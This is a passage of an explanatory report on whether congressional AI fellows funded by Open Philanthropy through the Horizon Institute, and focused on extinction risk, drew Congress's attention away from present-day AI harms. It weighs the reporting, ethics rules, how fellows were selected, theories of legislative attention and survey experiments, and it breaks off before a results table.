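# Did AI fellows focused on extinction risk crowd out present-day AI harms in Congress?

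## What was reported about the AI fellows in Congress, and who paid them?

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, was paying for AI specialists to work in congressional offices. Critics said these specialists and the network of think tanks around them would draw Congress's attention away from the harms AI was already causing and toward the possibility that it would one day wipe out humanity.

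The specialists were congressional fellows, who work for a senator, a representative or a committee for a limited term, often a year, while an outside body pays their salary. Congressional offices rarely create such posts themselves and instead take people from existing programmes, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Internships in Congressional Offices*. Fellows do much the same work as permanent staff, including drafting bills and meeting lobbyists. The practice long predates the worry about AI. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, described one early case in *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* (2016). Starting in 2001, a fellow worked on energy policy in Senator Harry Reid's office for almost four years while an engineers' association paid the fellow $120,000 a year.

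Offices accept fellows because they cost nothing and because Congress has few technical experts of its own. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, its in-house source of technical advice, in 1995. House offices employed 3,040 fewer people in 2015 than in 1979, according to a Brookings Institution count quoted in a later POGO investigation, *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*. Travis Moore, a former legislative director to Representative Henry Waxman, told Politico that he had found nobody in Congress who could answer his questions about a cybersecurity bill, so he asked a big tech company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable".

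Existential risk is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Catastrophic risk also includes other mass-casualty outcomes, such as those from AI-assisted biological weapons. Present-day harms come from systems already in use and include biased decisions, surveillance, job loss, deepfakes and loss of privacy. Someone denied a loan by a biased system can testify about it, while the case for existential risk relies on argument and forecasts. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) made existential risk a high priority. Its money came mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Part of that movement puts existential risk first.

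### The Politico series

Brendan Bordelon reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, 13 October 2023) that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows across Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. He named six offices in Congress that had taken fellows. Three belonged to the senators on whom the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, relied most for AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans. Young's fellow worked on biosecurity. The fourth belonged to Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who had just proposed licensing for advanced AI and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. The other two were the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, which had since hired its fellow full-time.

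Six posts is a small number in an institution with thousands of staff, but their position made them newsworthy. Photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI that September showed at least two of the fellows, from the Heinrich and Rounds offices, in the room with senators and chief executives.

The money passed through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains fellows and helps to place them. Bordelon wrote that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first cohort. The Open Philanthropy (2022) grant record gives the sum as $2,869,940 and lists 15 fellows with their hosts. Ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. Of the two in Congress, one went to Heinrich and one to a Senate Commerce subcommittee. Most of the Capitol Hill posts that Bordelon described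 came later.

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said that Horizon's founders first ran the fellowship as consultants to the foundation, until they had their own legal entity. He would not give a figure for later spending. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, said that it now operated independently, but did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. In 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's nonprofits, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. The Examiner also counted nine Horizon fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

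Bordelon described the fellowship as part of a much larger pattern of giving. Open Philanthropy had given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in two grants, and more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation, a think tank with long-standing government ties, in the spring of 2023 alone. A week after his article, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that the foundation had spent over $330 million in total on harms from future AI. The fellowship was a minor expense by comparison, so critics of "the network" are mostly objecting to something other than the fellows.

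He also traced the foundation's links to two AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In 2016, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the foundation's AI policy grants, sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president. Levine replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and bought no equity, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz, who did have a financial interest in Anthropic, pledged to put any returns back into philanthropy.

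Other outlets repeated the story in stronger terms. Sage Lazzaro (2023), in Fortune, wrote of an organisation "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" overstates how secret the fellowship itself was, since Bordelon found several of the placements on Horizon's own website.

*Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023), published in the same series on 3 December, reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for six new AI fellows. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society that has sent fellows to Washington for 50 years, ran the programme. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, had proposed it to the head of AAAS over dinner in July, and the fellows had started work by October. They went to Heinrich and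 Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows, to Senators Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly, and to the Senate Banking Committee. AAAS said the five companies provided roughly 35 percent of the funding and had no part in choosing or placing the fellows. Horizon had also contributed $150,000 of what Zwetsloot called "leftover general funds".

Some experts Bordelon interviewed for the December article feared that Congress would neglect rules against biased or inaccurate AI systems. Critics had raised the same concern about the Horizon fellows two months earlier, but this time the suspected motive was commercial and unrelated to extinction.

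Levine and Zwetsloot both cited TechCongress, along with AAAS, as a precedent. Moore founded it after his time in Waxman's office, and it had placed nearly 100 fellows by the end of 2023. The LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman provided its first funding, but Moore said that for the past two years it had refused corporate money and relied on philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford foundations. He also considered it a "red flag" when an applicant wanted to work only on AI. TechCongress works similarly to Horizon, but its fellows cover technology in general. The fellows' interests listed in TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* (2026) range from export controls to teenagers' safety online.

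On 30 December, Bordelon published *When Silicon Valley's AI warriors came to Washington*, about the culture of effective altruists in the capital. It added little about the fellows but more about RAND, which he reported had played a crucial role in drafting President Biden's October executive order on AI. Several of the harshest comments came from researchers who spoke anonymously because they feared for their funding; one called the movement's arrival "an epic infiltration". Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, answered that it was a mistake to read a focus on catastrophic risk as "a dismissal of all other research".

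The Washington Post had covered a different part of the foundation's work in a July 2023 article by Nitasha Tiku, which the Anchorage Daily News also carried. Tiku described AI safety clubs on about 20 campuses and an Open Philanthropy fellowship that paid the clubs' undergraduate leaders as much as $80,000 a year. That fellowship is easy to confuse with Horizon's, but Tiku's article does not cover congressional fellows, whom Politico reported on. Tiku wrote that Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into a pipeline of AI safety talent. That figure conflicts with the $330 million that Matsakis gave three months later for a category that sounds broader, so both are best read as orders of magnitude.

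### What the law and the ethics rules allow

In his October article, Bordelon wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits like Horizon pay fellows on Capitol Hill or in the federal government, and the Examiner repeated the claim in 2025. This is plausible for federal departments but looks wrong for Congress. The act covers staff exchanges between "federal agencies" and outside bodies. The definition in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* includes executive agencies, the courts and a few legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but no House or Senate office or committee. The Office of Personnel Management can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, so there is a slight possibility that congressional offices could qualify, but it would be odd to call a senator's personal office an agency.

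The ethics rules of the two chambers are the better authority, and both forbid private subsidies for official work. The House adopted its ban in 1977, after a commission concluded that private corporations should not pay for the House's official business, according to a 1990 letter in the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022). An ethics committee then made an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and give no undue advantage to special interests. The Senate has a similar exception, and Senate Ethics Committee (2021) guidance includes a foundation as an example of a sponsor. An outside salary for a congressional fellow is therefore legal in itself.

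The exception limits what fellows may work on. In the House, a fellow should not have duties that bring the sponsor any direct or indirect benefit beyond what the fellow learns. The House Ethics Committee gives the example of a scientist on a drug company's payroll, who may serve on the Science Committee as long as she doesn't work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. In the Senate, under the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, a fellow whose pay comes primarily from "a single company, individual, or industry" may not work on issues related to that funder's interest. The same page also has a broader rule that a fellow in a programme funded by an outside entity may not work on issues related to that entity's interests.

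### The conflict-of-interest charge

Tim Stretton, who directs POGO's work on congressional oversight, argued in the October article that fellows should stay off any issue in which their funder has specific policy interests. He also said that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest. His principle is close to the Senate committee's broader wording. His description of the staffers fits Horizon's fellows less well, because Horizon's known funding came from a foundation and its donors, not AI companies. It fits the AAAS programme better, and Stretton objected to that programme too.

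Levine called the idea of a financial motive "misguided". Zwetsloot said that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon did not steer fellows to particular offices. He also denied that it screened applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. Levine's reply answers a charge of self-enrichment but not Stretton's main point, since a foundation can have a strong interest in AI policy without profiting from it. Zwetsloot's reply goes further, because if Horizon has no policy aims and is the sponsor that counts, a fellow's work has little to conflict with. But if the people who finance Horizon count as the sponsors, the Senate's test depends on whether the money came "primarily" from them, and Zwetsloot did not disclose their share. The AAAS fellows do rather well on the same test, with 35 percent of their funding coming from the industry. Neither Bordelon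 nor the Examiner reported that an ethics committee had found a Horizon fellow in breach of the rules.

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that using Horizon as an intermediary suggested an attempt to mask the fellows' ties to Open Philanthropy. He wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Open Philanthropy's grant record counts against deliberate concealment, at least for the first cohort, because it lists each fellow with the host office. But Skaggs had a point about the official disclosure system. The House requires no report at all. U.S. Senate Rule 41 requires a fellow's supervisor to report who pays the fellow and how much, at the start of the fellowship, every quarter and at the end. However, POGO found that nobody has to report where a fellowship programme gets its own money,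 so a form that named only Horizon would have been complete.

Compliance was poor long before Horizon existed. POGO checked AAAS's alumni directory against the Senate's files and found both required forms for only 30 percent of the 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018. About 14 percent of the reports fellows filed with the Senate between April 2016 and July 2018 left out the source of the income. POGO had two fellows of its own on House committees when it published these figures. It posts their stipends online and has them agree not to work on anything that would benefit POGO, which is stricter than what either chamber requires.

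Whether the fellows had a conflict of interest is a separate question from whether they crowded out attention to present-day harms, though the coverage often conflated the two. A conflict exists as soon as a fellow works on a matter in which the funder has an interest, even if the senator ignores the fellow's memos and Congress spends more time on biased algorithms than ever before. Crowding out means that attention, staff time or legislation on present-day harms fell below what it would have been without the fellows. A permanent aide on the Senate payroll, with no outside donor, could cause this by persuading a committee to devote its only AI hearing of the year to bioweapons. Funding records and job assignments can settle whether a conflict existed, but determining whether crowding out occurred requires evidence of what Congress did and what it would otherwise have done.

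Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, later pressed the conflict-of-interest charge but showed no sympathy for the complaint that the fellows crowded out present-day harms. In 2024 he wrote to federal agencies that AI fellows with outside funding might be shaping policy to benefit their funders, and he named Moskovitz, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. In a letter to RAND that September, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) posted, he complained that Biden's executive order would discourage innovation and dismissed the government's AI safety standards as "woke". He was not asking for more rules against algorithmic bias. A conflict of interest does suggest a possible motive, since a funder with a stake in AI companies might be glad to see Congress occupied with distant dangers.

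## Were the fellows chosen for, and working on, extinction risk?

The charge assumes that the fellows cared about or worked on existential risk. Their work may not reflect their beliefs, because a senator can have a fellow who worries about extinction spend the year on chip subsidies, or ask one without that worry for a memo on runaway AI. Evidence about the fellows' beliefs comes mostly from how the programme recruited, while evidence about their work comes from published biographies and what the offices told reporters.

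### How the programme chose its fellows

Open Philanthropy recruited the first fellows in 2021, before Horizon existed. The organisers advertised the fellowship in *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* (2021), a post on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. Besides the right level of seniority, they wanted three things: "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities", a fit for policy work, and some expertise in emerging technology. Longtermism is the view that the long-run future has enormous moral importance. On this view, preventing extinction is one of the most important things anyone can do now.

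In a question-and-answer thread on the same site, *AMA the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, someone asked how the programme differed from TechCongress and AAAS. The organisers replied that fellows would have much the same experience, but that the team was "particularly excited" to support people who shared the foundation's focus on the long-term implications of a few technologies, especially AI and biosecurity. The team's forum account, Technology Policy Fellowship, also posted the prompts from the application form, including one about how the applicant's interests and plans aligned with Open Philanthropy's goals.

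The most explicit wording appeared where effective altruists were most likely to read it. On its own website, Open Philanthropy used milder wording, asking for "an interest in, experience with, or expertise relevant to" the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology on society. Someone who thought extinction far-fetched could easily meet that description, but would have had more trouble with "sufficient alignment".

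The version of Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* page for placements starting in 2023 kept the milder description. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon quoted another document from that recruiting round, which the foundation had last updated in August 2022. It described the programme as open to people who shared the foundation's "interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also said that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates "to share any particular worldview or affiliation". These statements are compatible if "interests" means subjects of study. For example, a pandemic researcher has an interest in catastrophic risk without holding any view on whether AI will kill everyone.

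Bordelon noticed that the language about shared interests was gone from Horizon's page by October 2023. Horizon's announcement for its 2024 cohort, which a forum user copied into *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, invited people interested in "AI, biosecurity, or related policy areas". The eligibility rules mentioned experience and credentials but not the funder's priorities. The call for the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* also asked for expertise in a technology and welcomed historians, lawyers and doctors. The 2026 call appeared on the effective altruism movement's opportunities board, so Horizon's adverts still reached that audience after the wording changed.

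Zwetsloot denied that Horizon screened for belief in long-term risk. That may have accurately described its practice in October 2023, but it does not settle how the fellows already in Congress were chosen. The 2024 cohort was the third, so every fellow in Congress when Bordelon published his article came from the first two, which the programme had recruited under Open Philanthropy's wording.

Levine went further and told Bordelon that even before Horizon became independent, Open Philanthropy had taken no "active role" in choosing, training or placing the fellows. This is believable if it means that consultants read the applications, and Zwetsloot has said that he ran the project independently. But the selection criteria went out in the foundation's name, and under the rules for the first cohort, fellows needed the foundation's agreement to renew for a second term. The organisers therefore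 seem to have chosen the first two cohorts partly for sharing the funder's priorities. It is harder to tell how strictly they applied that preference, and the best available clue is the people they picked.

### Who the first fellows were

Open Philanthropy published biographies of all 15 fellows in the 2022 cohort. Ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Three of the 15, none of whom went to Congress, had worked at institutes devoted to existential risk or the long-term future: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Center on Long-Term Risk.

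Some of the others had backgrounds that the programme's critics would have liked. One had worked on a Census Bureau project on bias in AI and had been an organiser for Data for Black Lives. That group helped convene a Capitol Hill briefing in September 2023 on the threat existing AI systems pose to civil rights, which Bordelon described as part of a counterweight to Open Philanthropy's network. Another had studied algorithmic fairness and joined a project on equity in civic technology at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. These biographies make it unlikely that the organisers wanted only people who thought present-day harms were a distraction. They do not prove that the organisers ignored the alignment criterion, because a person can care about both bias and extinction.

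The table covers the congressional placements from 2022 and 2023 that are on the public record. The backgrounds of the Heinrich and Commerce fellows come from Open Philanthropy's biographies, and most of the rest come from Bordelon's article. The article named no fellows, so matches between the two sources are inferred. The 2022 Commerce fellow is probably the one the committee later hired, and Heinrich's 2023 fellow may or may not be the one who arrived in 2022.

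| Office | Field | Background | Known work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Heinrich (2022 and 2023) | AI | Computational astrophysicist who had worked at Nvidia | Technology and energy; the Senate AI Caucus |
| Senate Commerce Committee (2022) | AI | Adviser to startups on government procurement, AI ethics researcher, former consumer protection paralegal | Largely the CHIPS and Science Act |
| Senator Young (2023) | Biosecurity | Not given | Mainly a national commission on biotechnology |
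| Senator Blumenthal (2023) | AI | OpenAI | Office would not say |
| Senator Rounds (2023) | AI | Not given | Attended the September Senate forum; office did not reply |
| House Science Committee (2023) | AI | Not given | The committee's AI priorities, including innovation and fairness |

The list may be incomplete. Horizon's first two cohorts had 35 fellows in total, and the 2023 biographies could list offices that Bordelon did not mention.

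### What they worked on in Congress

None of the offices described its fellow as working on extinction risk. The Commerce aide said its fellow had worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip manufacturing and funds research, some of it on AI. Young's spokesperson said the senator's fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and concentrated on Young's role on the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. Biosecurity can involve catastrophic risk, but a fellow who spends most of the year on a biotechnology commission has little time to steer the Senate's AI agenda.

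Heinrich's spokesperson said that the senator's fellow always worked "under the supervision of senior aides and legislative staff", and that the senator decided policy himself. This limits the fellow's authority more than their influence, because a supervisor who knows less about AI may not notice when a briefing overemphasizes one kind of risk. Offices also had a reason to play down the role of outsiders when a reporter asked about it.

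The charge fits Blumenthal's office best. He and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had proposed licensing, which people worried about catastrophic risk often favoured. His fellow had come directly from OpenAI, whose chief executive had urged Congress to adopt licensing. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with the plan, but said that the senator made his own decisions and put consumers before industry. It is plausible that the fellow helped, but there is no evidence either way. The OpenAI job is also weak evidence of the fellow's views. In an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot said that some former employees of big AI companies were "quite critical based on what they've seen there".

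When the Chronicle asked whether Open Philanthropy's position biased the fellows against short-term needs, Zwetsloot replied that fellows and their hosts set the agenda. Earlier in the interview he had given examples of their work: auditing AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa and biotechnology research in Russia. The first addresses present-day harms. But he was describing the whole fellowship, which was mostly outside Congress, and he did not say where the auditing took place. The fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology could have been the one doing it. The example shows that the programme paid for work on bias, but not that any senator heard about it from a Horizon fellow.

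The matching process also weakens Zwetsloot's assurance that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular offices. Under the original rules, finalists for Congress had three weeks to interview with offices and choose one. Open Philanthropy expected plenty of demand for fellows, noting that TechCongress had received seven placement offers for each fellow in 2020. People with that much choice tend to pick offices that work on their subject. If the programme favoured applicants who cared about long-term risk, they could have gathered in the offices writing AI bills without anybody sending them there. But the organisers told applicants that congressional fellows should be happy with "a relatively broad portfolio of policy issues", so a fellow who wanted to work only on extinction risk would have been a poor match.

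### Growth since 2023

Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, according to the Chronicle, and has since become much richer. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. The $11.8 million from Good Ventures is about 39 percent of that. Another $14 million came from the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money for donors who can stay anonymous, so Moskovitz and Tuna's real share could be higher. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon turns down donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes. Horizon could still accept money from a donor who expects the fellowship to attract the kind of people the donor favors.

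The number of fellows grew too. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated evaluation by the donor adviser Founders Pledge, counted more than 50 placements. In *Program Director Talent*, a job advertisement from around the start of 2026, Horizon reported well over 1,000 applications for its latest fellowship round. It also planned career workshops, a "Career Accelerator" and a second round of an AI policy leadership network for that year.

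Alumni may matter more than current fellows. More than 90 percent have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government, according to Horizon's call for applicants in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Their employers include the State Department, the Department of War and the biotechnology commission on which Young served. When a committee hires a former fellow, as Senate Commerce did, the outside salary that critics usually object to ends, but the person keeps the same views and contacts. This gives alumni a route to lasting influence, although the 90 percent figure covers all kinds of policy work and does not show how many deal with existential risk.

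Recent fellows vary. Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes* profiled a 2025 graduate who majored in economics, minored in education policy and poverty studies, and then joined the House Energy and Commerce Committee as a Horizon AI fellow. The hosts Horizon advertised in 2026 include the House Select Committee on the CCP, which deals with competition with China.

A Washington Examiner article on the fellows' work in November 2025 was also mainly about China. It opened with effective altruists' fear of an AI apocalypse, but the policy it linked to the fellows was export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. In a profile, Horizon credited a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee with "supporting export controls". Another fellow, at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, had studied whether they could reduce combined AI and biological risks.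 A third was placed with Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, while his office and Senator Elizabeth Warren's drafted letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks later introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for top chips. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill.

Many effective altruists support export controls because they fear what China might do with powerful AI and few safeguards. National security hawks support them to keep the Chinese military behind, and either group could write much the same memo in favour. The Examiner's findings therefore support the claim that some fellows worked on policies the funder's circle liked, but they are weak evidence that those fellows focused on extinction. Controls on chip exports are also quite different from the licensing regime that alarmed critics in 2023.

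An anonymous source close to Horizon told the Examiner that the fellows held a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism. The source's anonymity and ties to the institute make this weak evidence, but the Examiner also found that some fellows had published essays attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposing heavy regulation. Those essays suggest that Horizon did not strictly require fellows to believe in extinction risk, at least not the ones who wrote them.

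### Gaps in the public record

Nobody outside a congressional office can see most of what a fellow does there. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress, so the public cannot use it to request the memos, draft hearing questions or comments on bills that would show which risks a fellow emphasised. If a fellow spent months on chip subsidies and also persuaded a senator in a short conversation that AI might end the world, a biography would mention only the work on subsidies.

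Even a fellow's visible work can be hard to attribute. Heinrich and Rounds each had an AAAS fellow as well as one from Horizon in the autumn of 2023, so crediting an AI bill from either office to "the Horizon fellow" would be a guess. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023), a law firm's notice, lists Microsoft, Meta and Google among the former employers of that group of AAAS fellows. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) website has a biography of a former AI fellow for Rounds who came from technology startups and covered AI, technology and security, but it does not name the fellow's sponsor.

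The applications would be the best evidence on selection. Comparing accepted and rejected candidates with similar qualifications could show how much, if at all, concern about existential risk improved an applicant's chances. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Horizon has published such a comparison.

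## Does attention to extinction risk take attention from present-day harms?

Even a fellow who talked about nothing but extinction would crowd out present-day harms only if a senator's interest in extinction reduced their interest in those harms. The critics' argument has three premises: Congress has little attention for technology, well-funded experts steer that attention toward extinction, and attention to extinction reduces attention to present-day harms by the same amount.

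### The critics' premises

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, expressed the first premise when he told Politico in October 2023 that there was a sense in Washington that "we get one shot and then Congress is going to stop paying attention". *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, argues more generally that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited capacity, and funders have to choose. One of the four was a Google vice president, so the industry's critics are not the only people making this argument.

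Hardly anyone disputes that attention is limited, and *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) builds a theory of American politics on that fact. But Congress has no fixed quota of attention for AI, and its interest grew sharply after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the "one shot" view may be too pessimistic.

On the second premise, the AI researcher Deborah Raji said that Open Philanthropy's network far outmatched the loose alliance of civil rights groups. "They're so organized, they're so homogenous in their ideology," she said. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat with a computer science degree, said in Politico's 30 December article that "very few" of the tech-funded groups asked him to regulate facial recognition because of its bias. An anonymous researcher in the same article thought that sheer repetition was pushing lawmakers to focus on existential risk.

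Lieu's own record makes this less damning. He already knew about present-day harms, having warned in a January 2023 op-ed that facial recognition algorithms too often discriminate against people of colour, according to UCLA Blueprint (2023). The groups that came to see him may not have persuaded him, either. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reports that Lieu, by then co-chair of the House AI Task Force, said he would need to know the specific threat before legislating on advanced models. The task force's Republican chair, Jay Obernolte, called licensing "the wrong path" after months of conversations with IBM and its allies. However, even rejecting a bill on extinction risk takes time that a legislator like Lieu could spend on facial recognition.

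Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, stated the third premise most bluntly when she told the Washington Post that "the conversation is just hijacked". Representative Valerie Foushee, the senior Democrat on a House Science subcommittee, made a similar complaint at an October 2023 hearing. She said the debate tended to fixate on existential risks, which she called "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction". Her view carries some weight because she watched the debate from inside Congress. But she also used her time at the hearing to raise bias, privacy and disinformation, so the debate was not entirely fixated on existential risks.

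### The replies

Levine told the Post that algorithmic racism deserved a robust response and had the same root cause as the risks Open Philanthropy worked on: AI systems that don't behave as their programmers intended. If so, work on one problem should help with the other. For example, a rule requiring companies to test their models before release might catch both biased models and dangerous ones. But only some present-day harms have that cause. A surveillance system that correctly picks a protester out of a crowd is working as intended, and people often lose their jobs to AI because it works well.

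Levine also said that others had given the theoretical risks too little attention, partly because people saw them as speculative. Such neglect is a good reason for a foundation to fund a subject, but it doesn't show how the funding affects other subjects.

RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that the "analytic community" could and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside AI's other effects. RAND can probably do both, since it can use a new grant to hire more analysts. Doing both is harder for Congress, which has a fixed number of members.

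Open Philanthropy's Alexander Berger said that experts disagreed about existential risk and that people should weigh the arguments. He pointed out that critics had dismissed the foundation's pandemic work as speculative until COVID emerged. His points answer the objection that the danger is imaginary, but not the claim that attention to it leaves less for present-day harms, which could be true even if the danger is real.

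Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation and an ally of the effective altruists, said that Washington could work on near-term and existential risks at once. In the same interview he called questions about racial bias in facial recognition a "major distraction" from efforts to regulate AI. These positions are hard to reconcile, because the second implies that the issues compete for Congress's attention, so talk of extinction could also distract it from bias.

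In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that AI rules have to deal with both kinds of risk. Unlike the critics, he sees limited time and money as a reason to tackle them together. He also argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Richards and colleagues think that extinction by a rogue AI is unlikely enough that making it a global priority would be a mistake. Two people who disagreed about this could still agree that a fellow had displaced a hearing on bias, but one of them would think the tradeoff was worthwhile.

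Richards and colleagues also say that measures against extinction risk could hinder work on present-day harms, a problem that has little to do with time. Limits on releasing AI models openly might make sense against a runaway AI, but could get in the way of rules that promote transparency or prevent monopolies. They concede that talk of rogue superintelligence draws policymakers' attention to AI safety in general.

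### What outside help does to a legislator's priorities

Issues probably compete most when Congress is close to a decision. Congress can work on many issues at once through its committees, but it has to turn to one at a time to make decisions, a change political scientists call the "serial shift". *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress* (Lewallen, 2024) tested whether this shift frees committees to look at other issues or creates more conflict over the same one. It found more conflict, as committee members attached more separate views to their reports on an issue when it caused more disagreement at the decision stage. The effect was short-lived, and clearest for the environment, science and technology, and international affairs. The study did not compare different risks within AI policy.

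*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006), the best-known account of what outside help does, argues that lobbyists mostly give information, political intelligence and labour to legislators who already agree with them, rather than trying to change legislators' minds. In its model, a legislator divides limited effort between progress on the lobbyist's issue, $P_a$, and progress on everything else, $P_o$. Without help, more progress on one means less on the other. Help relaxes this limit, but the effect on $P_o$ depends on the kind of help.

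Sometimes the help works like a simple grant, as when a lobbyist supplies material for a speech that the legislator had already decided to give. The legislator saves time and can spend it on anything, so both $P_a$ and $P_o$ rise. Hall and Deardorff think the help more often resembles a matching grant, which is useful only if the legislator contributes effort too. For example, a lobbyist suggests a good amendment, and an aide drops other work to draft it and find support. $P_a$ then rises by more than it would with a simple grant, while $P_o$ may rise or fall, depending on how willing the legislator is to give up progress elsewhere.

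Fellows differ from lobbyists in ways that could make crowding out either less or more likely. A lobbyist helps only with the group's own issue, whereas an office can assign a fellow to any issue, which makes a fellow more like a simple grant. But a fellow also works in the office every day and can start projects that need other people's time. Hall and Deardorff predict that groups will help their strongest allies most, especially those in productive positions such as committee leaders. If fellowships follow the same pattern, the fellows mainly strengthened interests their senators already had. That would weaken the claim that the fellows steered Congress, but they could still have crowded out work on present-day harms.

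In an example with invented numbers, a senator has one technology aide, who works 40 hours a week. The senator spends two hours a week on AI and chairs a subcommittee with room for six AI hearings a year. A fellow then adds 40 staff hours a week, all on catastrophic risk.

| | Before the fellow | Fellow takes over the aide's work on catastrophic risk | Fellow's bill needs the aide's help and the senator's time |
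|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly staff hours: present-day harms | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Weekly staff hours: catastrophic risk | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| Senator's weekly minutes: present-day harms | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| Senator's weekly minutes: catastrophic risk | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Yearly hearings: present-day harms | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Yearly hearings: catastrophic risk | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In the middle case, a fellow who never works on bias still gives present-day harms ten extra staff hours a week. In the last case, present-day harms get less attention by every measure, even though the office has twice as much labour as before. Foundations can pay for more staff hours, but not for more hearing slots or a longer day for the senator. Even so, the time spent on extinction risk doesn't have to come from present-day harms. The senator could take the extra half-hour from farm policy, and one hearing can cover both kinds of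 risk.

### Experiments on the public

The most direct test of the distraction argument used members of the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short lead texts about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across topics.

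Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits on whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years and how significant they would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third.

The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. A negative number would suggest that the headlines distracted people from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few striking results will turn up by chance, so the p-values in brackets are adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually count a result as statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

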